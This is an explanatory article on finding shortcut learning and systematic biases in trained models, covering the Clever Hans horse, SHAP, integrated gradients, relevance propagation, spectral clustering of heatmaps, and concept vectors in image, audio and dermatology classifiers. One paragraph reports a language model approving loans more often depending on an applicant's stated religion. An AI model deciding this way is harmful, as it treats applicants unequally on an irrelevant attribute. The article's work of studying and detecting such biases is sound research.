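# Detecting systematic biases and spurious shortcuts in trained models beyond per-example attribution

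## Shortcuts, and what an explanation of one prediction shows

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its developers usually judge it by its score on a test set, a batch of examples that they kept back from training. A model can score well by relying on a cue that accompanies the right answer in those examples but has nothing to do with the task, such as a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph. Such a model is called a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The most popular methods for explaining models explain one prediction at a time, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review by Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), reports that these methods often fail to reveal that a model depends on such a cue.

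### The horse and the questioner

The horse Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who showed him to visitors daily and never charged a fee. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, or by nodding or shaking his head. He seemed able to add fractions, work out dates, read German and identify the note that spoiled a chord. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Fraud also looked unlikely because Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away.

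*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German edition 1907) describes tests that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran in October and November 1904. He mainly varied who knew the answer. He showed the horse cards with numerals on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the card. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that nobody knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioner knew the sum.

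The horse was evidently getting the answer from the people around him, and the next step was to find out how. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 tests where he could. An earlier round with smaller blinders was much less clear because Hans kept straining to look around the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those doubtful tests right. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse did not need to see anyone.

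Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head up very slightly, and the horse stopped. To check this, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, the horse tapped 20 times. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until 14, it tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same result.

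Thousands of spectators, including experts looking for a signal, had watched Hans for months, but no single performance revealed that he was relying on one. Someone discovered this by comparing sets of trials that differed in one condition and then deliberately changing the suspected cue.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Its toy example is a neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures that follow the same pattern, but it falls to random guessing when position no longer depends on shape, because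 it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three score well on a test set drawn in the same way as the training set, so the scores cannot show which rule a network learned. A shortcut can therefore go undetected in ordinary testing, which is why Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts between overfitted rules, which work on the training examples but fail on the ordinary test set, and the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change. A shortcut passes the ordinary test but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the label (the right answer attached to each example). For instance, networks that learned to recognise cows by the pasture around them fail on a cow on a beach.

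Which rule counts as intended is a human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues concede. Grass is evidence of cows, and a model used only on images of pastures could rely on it indefinitely without harm. People call grass a shortcut because they want a cow detector to find the animal.

A spurious correlation is a statistical association in the data between a label and an attribute that, in the wording of Pathak and colleagues, does not reflect a meaningful or causal relationship. It exists before anyone trains a model on the data, and a given model may or may not use it.

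### Correlated, readable, relied upon

The claim that a model "has learned" a suspicious attribute could be about the data, the model's internals or its behaviour. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, but people often confuse the three.

One can check whether the attribute is correlated with the label by counting examples, without a model. Geirhos and colleagues call such a correlation a shortcut opportunity, which a model may or may not use. In the star-and-moon data, position predicts the label perfectly, but they note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut.

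To test whether a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, contain information about an attribute, a researcher can train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to predict the attribute from them. The attribute might be whether a picture contains grass. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. For example, suppose a network has two internal units, one copying feature x₁ and the other copying feature x₂, and its output equals the first unit. A probe can recover x₂ perfectly, even though changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

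A model relies on an attribute if its output changes when the attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. Only then is the attribute part of the model's decision rule. Reliance is also the hardest to establish, because it requires changing the attribute alone and confirming that the change took effect. The small blinders failed on this point.

Pfungst's work with the horse illustrates all three sorts of evidence. With stopwatches, he and his colleagues checked that the head-jerk usually came just before Hans stopped tapping, which is a correlation. They found that Hans responded accurately to the jerk from up to three and a half metres away and not at all beyond four and a half, which is evidence about what he could perceive. The deliberate jerks that turned 13 into 20 were the evidence that he relied on it, and Pfungst treated them as the test of everything he had inferred from watching.

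### How SHAP and integrated gradients divide up a prediction

Feature attribution looks like a convenient way to find out which features a model relies on. It takes one input and one prediction and scores each feature of the input (such as a table column, a word or a pixel). For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes feature attribution as extremely popular. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP and integrated gradients.

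Both need something to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a situation in which the cause was absent. For a model, the baseline represents that absence. It may be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a distribution of inputs, such as the training data.

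SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write F for the set of all M features, f for the model, x for the input, and v(S) for the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set S:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left(f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\right)$$

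The score of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The calculation starts with no features known, so the best guess is the average output. It then reveals the input's features one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came before it, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order and averages the steps that belong to feature i. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of possible sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software approximates the sum.

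Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, works with slopes. The gradient of a model with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes a little. A plain gradient at the input can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. The remedy is to walk in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, average the slope along the way, and multiply by the distance covered:

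$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full increase in the output.

Because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline, a feature with the same value in both gets a score of zero, however the model uses it. For example, with an all-black baseline image, the pixels of a black mark on a scan get no attribution, even if the model's decision depends on the mark.

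The two methods share a property called completeness, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write for a baseline distribution μ as

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

The scores add up to the model's output on this input minus its average output on the baseline. For integrated gradients with a single baseline input, that average is the model's output on the baseline input. With a random baseline, the average is over the draws. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), which builds a dataset-wide method on such scores, gives the same identity for the random case.

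A small example shows how the scores are calculated. Let f = x₁ + 2·x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1, each averages 0.5 over the baseline data, and the two are independent. The average output is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5. For the input (1,1), the output is 3. Revealing x₁ = 1 first raises the expected output from 1.5 to 2.0, and revealing x₂ = 1 then raises it to 3.0. In the other order, the steps are 1.5 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 3.0. In both orders, x₁ contributes 0.5 and x₂ contributes 1.0, which add up to the difference between the output and the average, 3 − 1.5. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a shorter calculation, which multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between its value and its average. The scores for all four possible inputs are shown below.

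| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same numbers when averaged over the same baseline data. With the single baseline (0,0), however, the scores for (1,1) become 1 and 2, even though the model and input are unchanged. The methods can also disagree on the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley scores split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer their own method, integrated gradients, for other reasons, but they admit that the choice seems somewhat subjective in this case.

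Correlated features cause more trouble, because a score meant to describe the model then also depends on correlations in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always take the same value, and the model is f = 2·x₂, which ignores x₁. On the input (1,1) the output is 2, and the average output is 1. Knowing x₁ also determines x₂, so revealing x₁ first moves the expected output from 1 to 2. SHAP in its original definition averages over the two orders of revealing the features and gives x₁ a score of 0.5, although changing x₁ never alters the output. A common variant avoids this by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones, so x₁ correctly scores zero. However, the calculation then includes the model's outputs on inputs such as (1,0), which never occur in the data.

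### Why a preference shows up only across many inputs

A score describes one input, but a systematic preference is a pattern across a population of inputs, and a small one may leave most individual decisions unchanged. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models loan applications in two versions that differed, as far as possible, in a single attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the text gave them a minority religion. Over 2,500 applications, that is a net difference of about 93 decisions, far too many to be explained by chance. Yet if few decisions flipped the other way, well over nine in ten applicants got the same answer in both versions. Someone who studied one application, or even ten, could easily have missed the preference.

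Arcuschin and colleagues call this shift a bias. They use the word descriptively, to mean a systematic change in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, and it has that meaning from here on. Whether a bias is unfair depends on the task. A lender's model that favours applicants with steady incomes is biased in this sense, but not necessarily unfair.

Explaining a single prediction may not reveal a shortcut if the input lacks the cue. In the small example with the baseline (0,0), the input (1,0) gets a score of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which gives no sign that x₂ has twice the weight of x₁. The average baseline works better here because it gives x₂ a score of −1.0 for being absent. Absence is harder to show in a photograph. If a cow detector fails on a beach because there is no grass, the heatmap can only mark what is in the picture, such as the sand. Even when the cue is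 present and scores high, we can't tell from one explanation whether the model relies on it in general or only in that picture.

One remedy is to average the scores over many inputs, as practitioners routinely do. This helps, but positive and negative scores can cancel. In the table above, the scores of x₁ and x₂ each average to exactly zero over the four inputs. For any model, the sum of all features' scores must average to zero over the baseline population, because by completeness each input's scores sum to its output minus the average output. Averaging only over inputs that have the cue gives +1.0 for x₂ in this example, and this works as long as the cue pushes the output in the same direction for all of them.

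Averaging explanations over many examples may often fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose a model adds a point when a cue is present in one type of application and subtracts a point when it is present in another. Suppose also that the two types are equally common, and that the cue is present in half of the applications, independently of type. With type as the only other feature, SHAP gives the cue +0.25 in applications of the first type that have it and −0.25 in those of the second. The average over all applications with the cue is zero, so a reader would conclude that the cue is harmless, even though it raises or lowers each of their scores by a full point. Sorting the explanations into groups before summarising them, as some researchers do with heatmaps, at least keeps such cases apart.

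Averaging the absolute scores prevents the cancelling and correctly ranks x₂ above x₁ in the small example. But it gives the same result for f = x₁ − 2·x₂, so it shows that x₂ matters without showing whether increasing x₂ raises or lowers the output. That direction is most of what a reader needs to know when asking, for example, whether a lender's model favours or penalises a religion.

A model can depend on a feature even when the feature's average absolute SHAP score is zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs an example with two features whose values in the data all lie on a ring. The variant of SHAP that draws features independently produces combinations off the ring, where the function's values can be chosen freely. They can be chosen so that one feature's score is zero at every point on the ring, although the function depends on that feature.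 The example is artificial, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader result about scores for single inputs. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, the scores from SHAP or integrated gradients can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

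## Grouping thousands of explanations to find a source tag in horse photographs

Sorting explanations into groups can reveal behaviour that a model shows on only some of its inputs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a way to do this for whole classes of images. Their main example is a classifier that recognised some horse photographs by a line of text in the corner.

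### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images labelled for twenty kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the patterns of light and dark in small patches. It produces a separate summary for each of eight overlapping areas of the image (the whole, three strips and four quarters) and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then on PASCAL images.

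On horses, the older Fisher vector model reached an average precision of 80.45% and the network 81.60%. (Average precision is 100% when a classifier ranks every image with a horse above every image without one.) These scores gave no reason to suspect a problem with how the Fisher vector model classified horses. It did far worse on dogs, at 42.28% against the network's 76.17%, so anyone looking for problems in the results would probably have started with dogs.

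The heatmaps differed much more than the scores. The network's heatmap for a horse photograph highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where a small copyright notice named the source of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags on about 20% of the horse images, in both the training and test sets. The benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags.

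They then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. Only the tag differed between the two versions of each picture, so these results are direct evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag.

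A comparison across the test images supports the same conclusion. The Fisher vector model detected a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged photographs than in untagged ones, while the network's detection rate differed little between the two. This would be weaker evidence on its own, because the tagged photographs all came from one horse-themed website and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

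Only the Fisher vector model picked up the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point to how this model divides up the image, which gives its linear classifier separate inputs for the corner where the tag sits. The network had also already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

### How the heatmaps were made

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature-attribution method that starts from the model's output and divides it up among the units of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

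$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. Each unit in the layer below receives a share of R_j proportional to its contribution.

Suppose the output is 10, with one hidden unit contributing 6 and another 4. If pixel A supplied two thirds of the first unit's input and pixel B the remaining third, A receives 4 of the 6 and B receives 2. If B alone fed the second unit, B also receives that unit's 4. The final scores are 4 for A and 6 for B. They add up to the output, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output.

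### From heatmaps to clusters

A person found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. This is slow and depends on luck, because not every input contains the cue, as Delzer and Bender note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). With a tag on one horse image in five, a random sample of ten would contain no tag about 11% of the time. If the tag were on one image in fifty, the figure would be about 82%.

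Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues propose, analyzes all the heatmaps of a class together. It first computes a heatmap for every image in the class, then shrinks each one to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the relevance within each cell. This makes images of different shapes comparable and speeds up the later steps. The exact grid size seems not to matter much, since grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

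The next step is to build a graph in which every heatmap is a point, with links to the few heatmaps most similar to it. Write w_ij = 1 if either of heatmaps i and j is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These numbers form a matrix W. A second matrix, D, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The analysis then uses the eigenvalues of

$$L=D-W$$

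which are a set of numbers that describe how well connected the graph is. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph.

For example, take four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The heatmaps now form a single connected piece, but the jump from 0.1 to 2 still indicates two groups. Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate pieces, so the researcher looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, known as an eigengap. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale L to compare classes of different sizes.) A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person examines each group's images and heatmaps.

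The eigenvalues indicated four groups for the Fisher vector model's horse images. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. In the remaining two it was on the tag. One of these was for upright photographs and the other for wide ones, presumably because shrinking them to the same square grid puts the tag in different places.

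Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran the analysis on the photographs themselves and on the neural network's heatmaps, but neither produced separate groups for the tag. The tag covers only a few pixels, so photographs with and without it look much alike. It stands out only in the heatmaps of a model that relies heavily on it.

A group of this kind is much better evidence of how the model generally behaves than a single heatmap. If relevance falls on the same corner in dozens of photographs, the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one picture. The researcher also gets a list of the affected images and can edit them to check whether the model relies on the cue. That check is still necessary because the cluster is unreliable if the attributions in it are inaccurate.

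Rediscovering the tag was an easy test of SpRAy because the researchers already knew about it. The neural network, which had seemed the more sensible of the two models, was a better test. The researchers had looked through its heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing anything wrong, but SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane images in which the relevance was on the top and bottom borders.

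The cause was how the researchers had prepared the images. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this adds plain blue bands. Any other way of making the images square lowered the average aeroplane score on photographs of aeroplanes. The drop was largest with random noise in the bands and smallest with plain sky blue.

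They repeated the test on photographs without aeroplanes, and adding bands of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was larger in wide photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than in upright ones, which need it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps. Together, these tests are convincing evidence that the network relied on the borders to some extent, though it still relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves.

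### A thousand classes of ImageNet

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to ImageNet. They first tested whether it would be enough to search for images with unusual activations, which is simpler. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and trained a network on them. The search was hardly better than guessing at finding the patched images.

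The same search worked perfectly when the researchers put the patch on images of other things and relabelled those images as aeroplanes. The patch was then the only link between each image and its label. A natural shortcut usually appears alongside the real object, as the tag does with the horse, so the images that contain it don't look unusual.

Anders and colleagues studied VGG-16, a widely used image network. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for anyone to examine the eigenvalues of each, so they gave each class a separability score and inspected the classes with the highest scores. The score is high when a class's heatmaps form tight clusters that lie far apart.

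They found artefacts in several classes. Garbage truck images had a watermark in the corner, and mountain bike images had a grey border. Carton images had Chinese characters across the middle and a website's watermark at the bottom right. Many jigsaw puzzle images had the outlines of puzzle pieces over the whole picture, and many stoles (a kind of shawl) were on mannequins, whose heads got high relevance. The laptop class had the highest score because it contained a large group of nearly identical computer renderings of the same laptop lid.

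To measure how much an artefact mattered, Anders and colleagues pasted it onto every validation image from 100 classes and checked how far accuracy fell. A large artefact can also lower accuracy by hiding part of the picture, so they compared two versions of the network. Both had the same extra training, except that for one the artefact was added to images from all the classes, so that it no longer indicated any particular class.

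The jigsaw pattern had by far the largest effect. When every image had the pattern, the ordinary version's accuracy collapsed, while the corrected version got about half of the images right. Practice at recognising partly hidden objects may explain some of this difference, but the gap is large enough that reliance on the pattern is the most likely explanation. The corrected version also did clearly better with the Chinese characters and slightly better with the mannequin heads.

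For the garbage-truck watermark, however, the two versions did about equally well, and neither lost much accuracy. Anders and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, given how strongly the heatmaps highlighted the watermark. It happened possibly because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. A watermark could raise the garbage-truck score in every image without often lifting it above the score for the right class. Whatever the reason, the tight cluster and bright heatmaps were a poor guide to how many decisions the watermark would change.

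Mannequin heads are harder to test than watermarks because they vary in position and appearance. To test them, Anders and colleagues also changed the network's activations directly, by adding a direction that separates stoles on mannequins from other stoles. When they did this at one layer, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for stoles rose from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is the highest score in an image. But heatmaps showed that the direction at this layer also responded to the stole itself, so the change can't be attributed entirely to the mannequin heads.

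### What clusters can miss

The original SpRAy compares where relevance falls, so it works best for cues that occupy their own part of the image. A colour cast over the whole picture overlaps with the object, so a heatmap that highlights the object could reflect either its shape or its colour. Delzer and Bender suggest computing attributions for units in deeper layers instead, where such cues are more likely to have separate units.

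Anders and colleagues tested a colour cue on handwritten digits. They trained ten networks, and for each one they coloured 20% of the images of a single digit. They kept the colour channels separate in the attributions so that the method could detect colour. It separated the coloured images clearly for six of the ten digits. For the digit 8, the separability score was close to zero even though the network had learned the shortcut and tended to classify coloured digits as 8. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a class is free of shortcuts. On ImageNet, they also found artefacts among the 20 lowest-scoring classes they checked by hand.

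If a model relies on the same cue in nearly every image of a class, that cue may not form a separate cluster. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mostly by the water around them, and the heatmaps for boats formed one main group with one or two loosely attached smaller ones, so someone has to inspect the main group too. A cue that is missing from the inspected images can't produce a cluster, however strongly the model would respond to it.

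Rare combinations make it harder in practice to correct a model. Many correction methods require a subgroup label for each training image. For example, in one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, smiling faces usually have a bold watermark and other faces a faint one, so the subgroups are the four combinations of expression and watermark. One method retrains the last layer of the network on equal numbers of images from each subgroup, and another gives more weight to the subgroups where the model does worst.

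People rarely have these labels, so Delzer and Bender tested each such method twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They used scarce data and very strong spurious correlations, as might occur in medicine. They conclude that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or the subgroups are very unequal in size. This is a problem because the correction depends most on the rare images, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark.

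A person still has to interpret even a well-separated cluster, because the separability score doesn't show whether the cluster reflects a shortcut. In the ImageNet class for swimming trunks, the two best-separated clusters at one layer contained good examples of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which Anders and colleagues count as a shortcut, though someone else might reasonably regard a bare torso as useful context for swimwear.

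### Recurring sounds in audio classifiers

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use language models for part of this interpretation. Their method groups descriptions of sounds instead of heatmaps, so the suspicious sound doesn't have to occur at the same point in every recording.

The method estimates how important each 100-millisecond segment is by silencing different combinations of segments and recording how the classifier's output changes. It keeps only the most important tenth, and six audio-language models describe those segments. Another language model then takes the descriptions for 30 recordings of a class and picks out five concepts that recur in that class but not in others. To guard against inaccurate descriptions, a concept counts only if the descriptions from at least three of the six audio models lead to it.

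To create a test with known answers, Bolaños and colleagues chose five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause and laughter. For each pair they trained two classifiers, for example one on applause that always came with laughter and one on applause that never did. The table shows the results for the classifiers trained with the companion sound. Recall here is the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it correctly rejected.

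| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

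In four of the five cases, recall fell significantly without the companion sound, and Bolaños and colleagues count these four as learned shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them. For birds it produced only "continuous sound", though someone listening to the recordings could probably identify the wind. It found no clock in the dog recordings, which is correct if the classifier did not rely on clocks.

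The evidence that the classifiers learned these shortcuts is stronger for liquids than for birds. The target recordings with the companion are different from those without it, so one set may be easier to classify. Even the classifier trained on birds without wind had higher recall on the windy recordings (0.845) than on those without wind (0.762), so almost half of the fall for birds could have nothing to do with a shortcut. For liquids, the classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both sets, which makes the large fall in the table much more convincing.

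Bolaños and colleagues report that the method never named a companion sound for a classifier that had not learned to use it. But for the classifier trained on applause without laughter, it listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" as well as applause. The researchers think that "explosion" was misidentified applause and that the beeps were music clips cut short. Crowd noise was common in the applause recordings, and they suggest that the method may have found an unplanned shortcut, but they did not test whether removing the crowd noise changes the classifier's output.

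## Testing and discovering concepts in skin-lesion classifiers

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light. Researchers use public collections of the resulting photographs to train classifiers to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In one collection, ISIC2019, some photographs show colourful band-aids, mostly next to benign lesions. A classifier can therefore learn to associate band-aids with benign lesions and might miss a melanoma in a patient wearing one. Rulers and ink marks appear mostly beside malignant lesions, so they could lead the classifier to label a benign lesion as malignant.

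The copyright tag on the horse photographs showed up in clusters of heatmaps because it always sat in the same corner, but band-aids vary in colour and position. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) therefore also searched the network's internal activations, where a band-aid may produce a similar response wherever it lies. They looked for concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "has a band-aid", rather than single pixels.

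### Finding band-aids in the activations

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues took a ResNet50 image network that had been trained on ImageNet and trained it further on ISIC2019. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, and kept the relevance scores from a late layer. For each channel in that layer (a group of units that apply the same filter across the image), they recorded only the highest score and discarded its position. This gives each image a list of numbers for how much each channel contributed to the prediction.

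The researchers compared these lists within one class at a time and looked for images that the network classified in an unusual way. One cluster consisted entirely of images with band-aids. In the melanoma class, images with rulers formed another. When they clustered ordinary heatmaps instead, the ruler images were scattered, so that analysis alone would probably have missed them.

One can also compare channels by their relevance scores. Two channels are alike if they matter for the same images, and a group of channels unlike the rest may respond to an artefact. In ResNet50, one such group responded to band-aids, and others to rulers and a bluish tint.

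A medical expert has to inspect these groups, just as a person has to inspect clusters of heatmaps, and very common artefacts can again go unnoticed. For example, when the researchers added timestamps to images of diseased bowels, the timestamps did not clearly stand out as an unusual concept.

### How much a band-aid changes

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of band-aids by cutting them out of photographs and pasting them onto the test images. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for ResNet-18 and from 0.87 to 0.82 for EfficientNet-B0. They describe this impact as minimal.

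The average loss may understate the danger, because a band-aid that pushes the output towards "benign" should cause extra errors mainly on malignant lesions. If a fifth of the test images were melanomas and all the extra errors fell on them, a loss of 5 points overall would be a loss of 25 points on melanomas. But some of the loss may be unrelated to a shortcut, because a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion. The researchers also warn that the automatic cutting and pasting is error-prone.

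Heatmaps were again a poor indicator of the effect's size. About 26% of the relevance in ResNet-18 and 37% in EfficientNet-B0 was on the band-aid, yet both networks lost the same amount of accuracy.

Other artefacts can reduce accuracy far more. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to some melanoma images but no other images. A ResNet50 trained on these data had an accuracy of 0.87 on test images without the circle and 0.28 when every test image had it. Unlike real band-aids, which sometimes appear with lesions that are not benign, the circle was a perfect sign of melanoma in the training data.

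### From example images to a direction

Once someone suspects a concept, they can test for it with a concept activation vector (CAV), a method from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The activations of a layer with m units are a list of m numbers, which one can treat as a point in m-dimensional space. The CAV is a direction in this space that leads from images without the concept towards images with it. There are four steps:

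1. Collect example images with the concept, such as photographs with band-aids, and other images without it.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It learns a weight for each unit, and the points where the weighted sum equals a threshold form a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector of weights, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and scale it to length 1.

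The examples do not have to come from the network's training data. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

A CAV can help find more images with the same artefact. To score how strongly the concept is present in an image, we multiply the image's activations by the CAV, unit by unit, and add up the results. With a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (1, 2), the score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues ranked images by this score and found rulers that earlier annotators had missed. A person can correct those labels, compute a better CAV and repeat the search. CAVs generally detected artefacts better than the best single unit did, though the right layer depended on the artefact.

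As with any probe, a good ranking does not show that the network relies on the artefact.

### How TCAV scores a class

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) adds the output to the analysis. Write a(x) for the activations of input x at the chosen layer, h_k for the function that turns these activations into the score of class k, and v for the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S(x)=\nabla h_k\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

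This is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a little in the direction of the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which it rises:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in class } k \text{ with } S(x)>0}{\text{number of inputs in class } k}$$

For example, suppose that for ten photographs of benign lesions, the sensitivities of the "benign" score along the CAV for band-aids are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 and −1.5. Eight of the ten are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if those eight were all 0.001, because only the sign counts.

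A high score can also occur by chance. Any two sets of images yield a direction, even if both sets are random. If the chosen layer feeds straight into the output through a weighted sum, the slope along a given direction is the same for every image, so practically any direction scores exactly 0 or 1, and random directions score 1 about half the time.

Kim and colleagues therefore compute the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images for comparison each time. A random concept's scores should average about 0.5, so they accept a concept only if its average differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one network, this test removed misleading high scores for "dotted" in the zebra class. But with so many runs, even a small difference can pass the test. If 500 scores averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would be more than three standard errors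 from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could check independently. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing its accuracy on photographs without them. The TCAV scores agreed closely with these results. For taxis, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, while for cucumbers the balance depended on how reliable the training captions had been.

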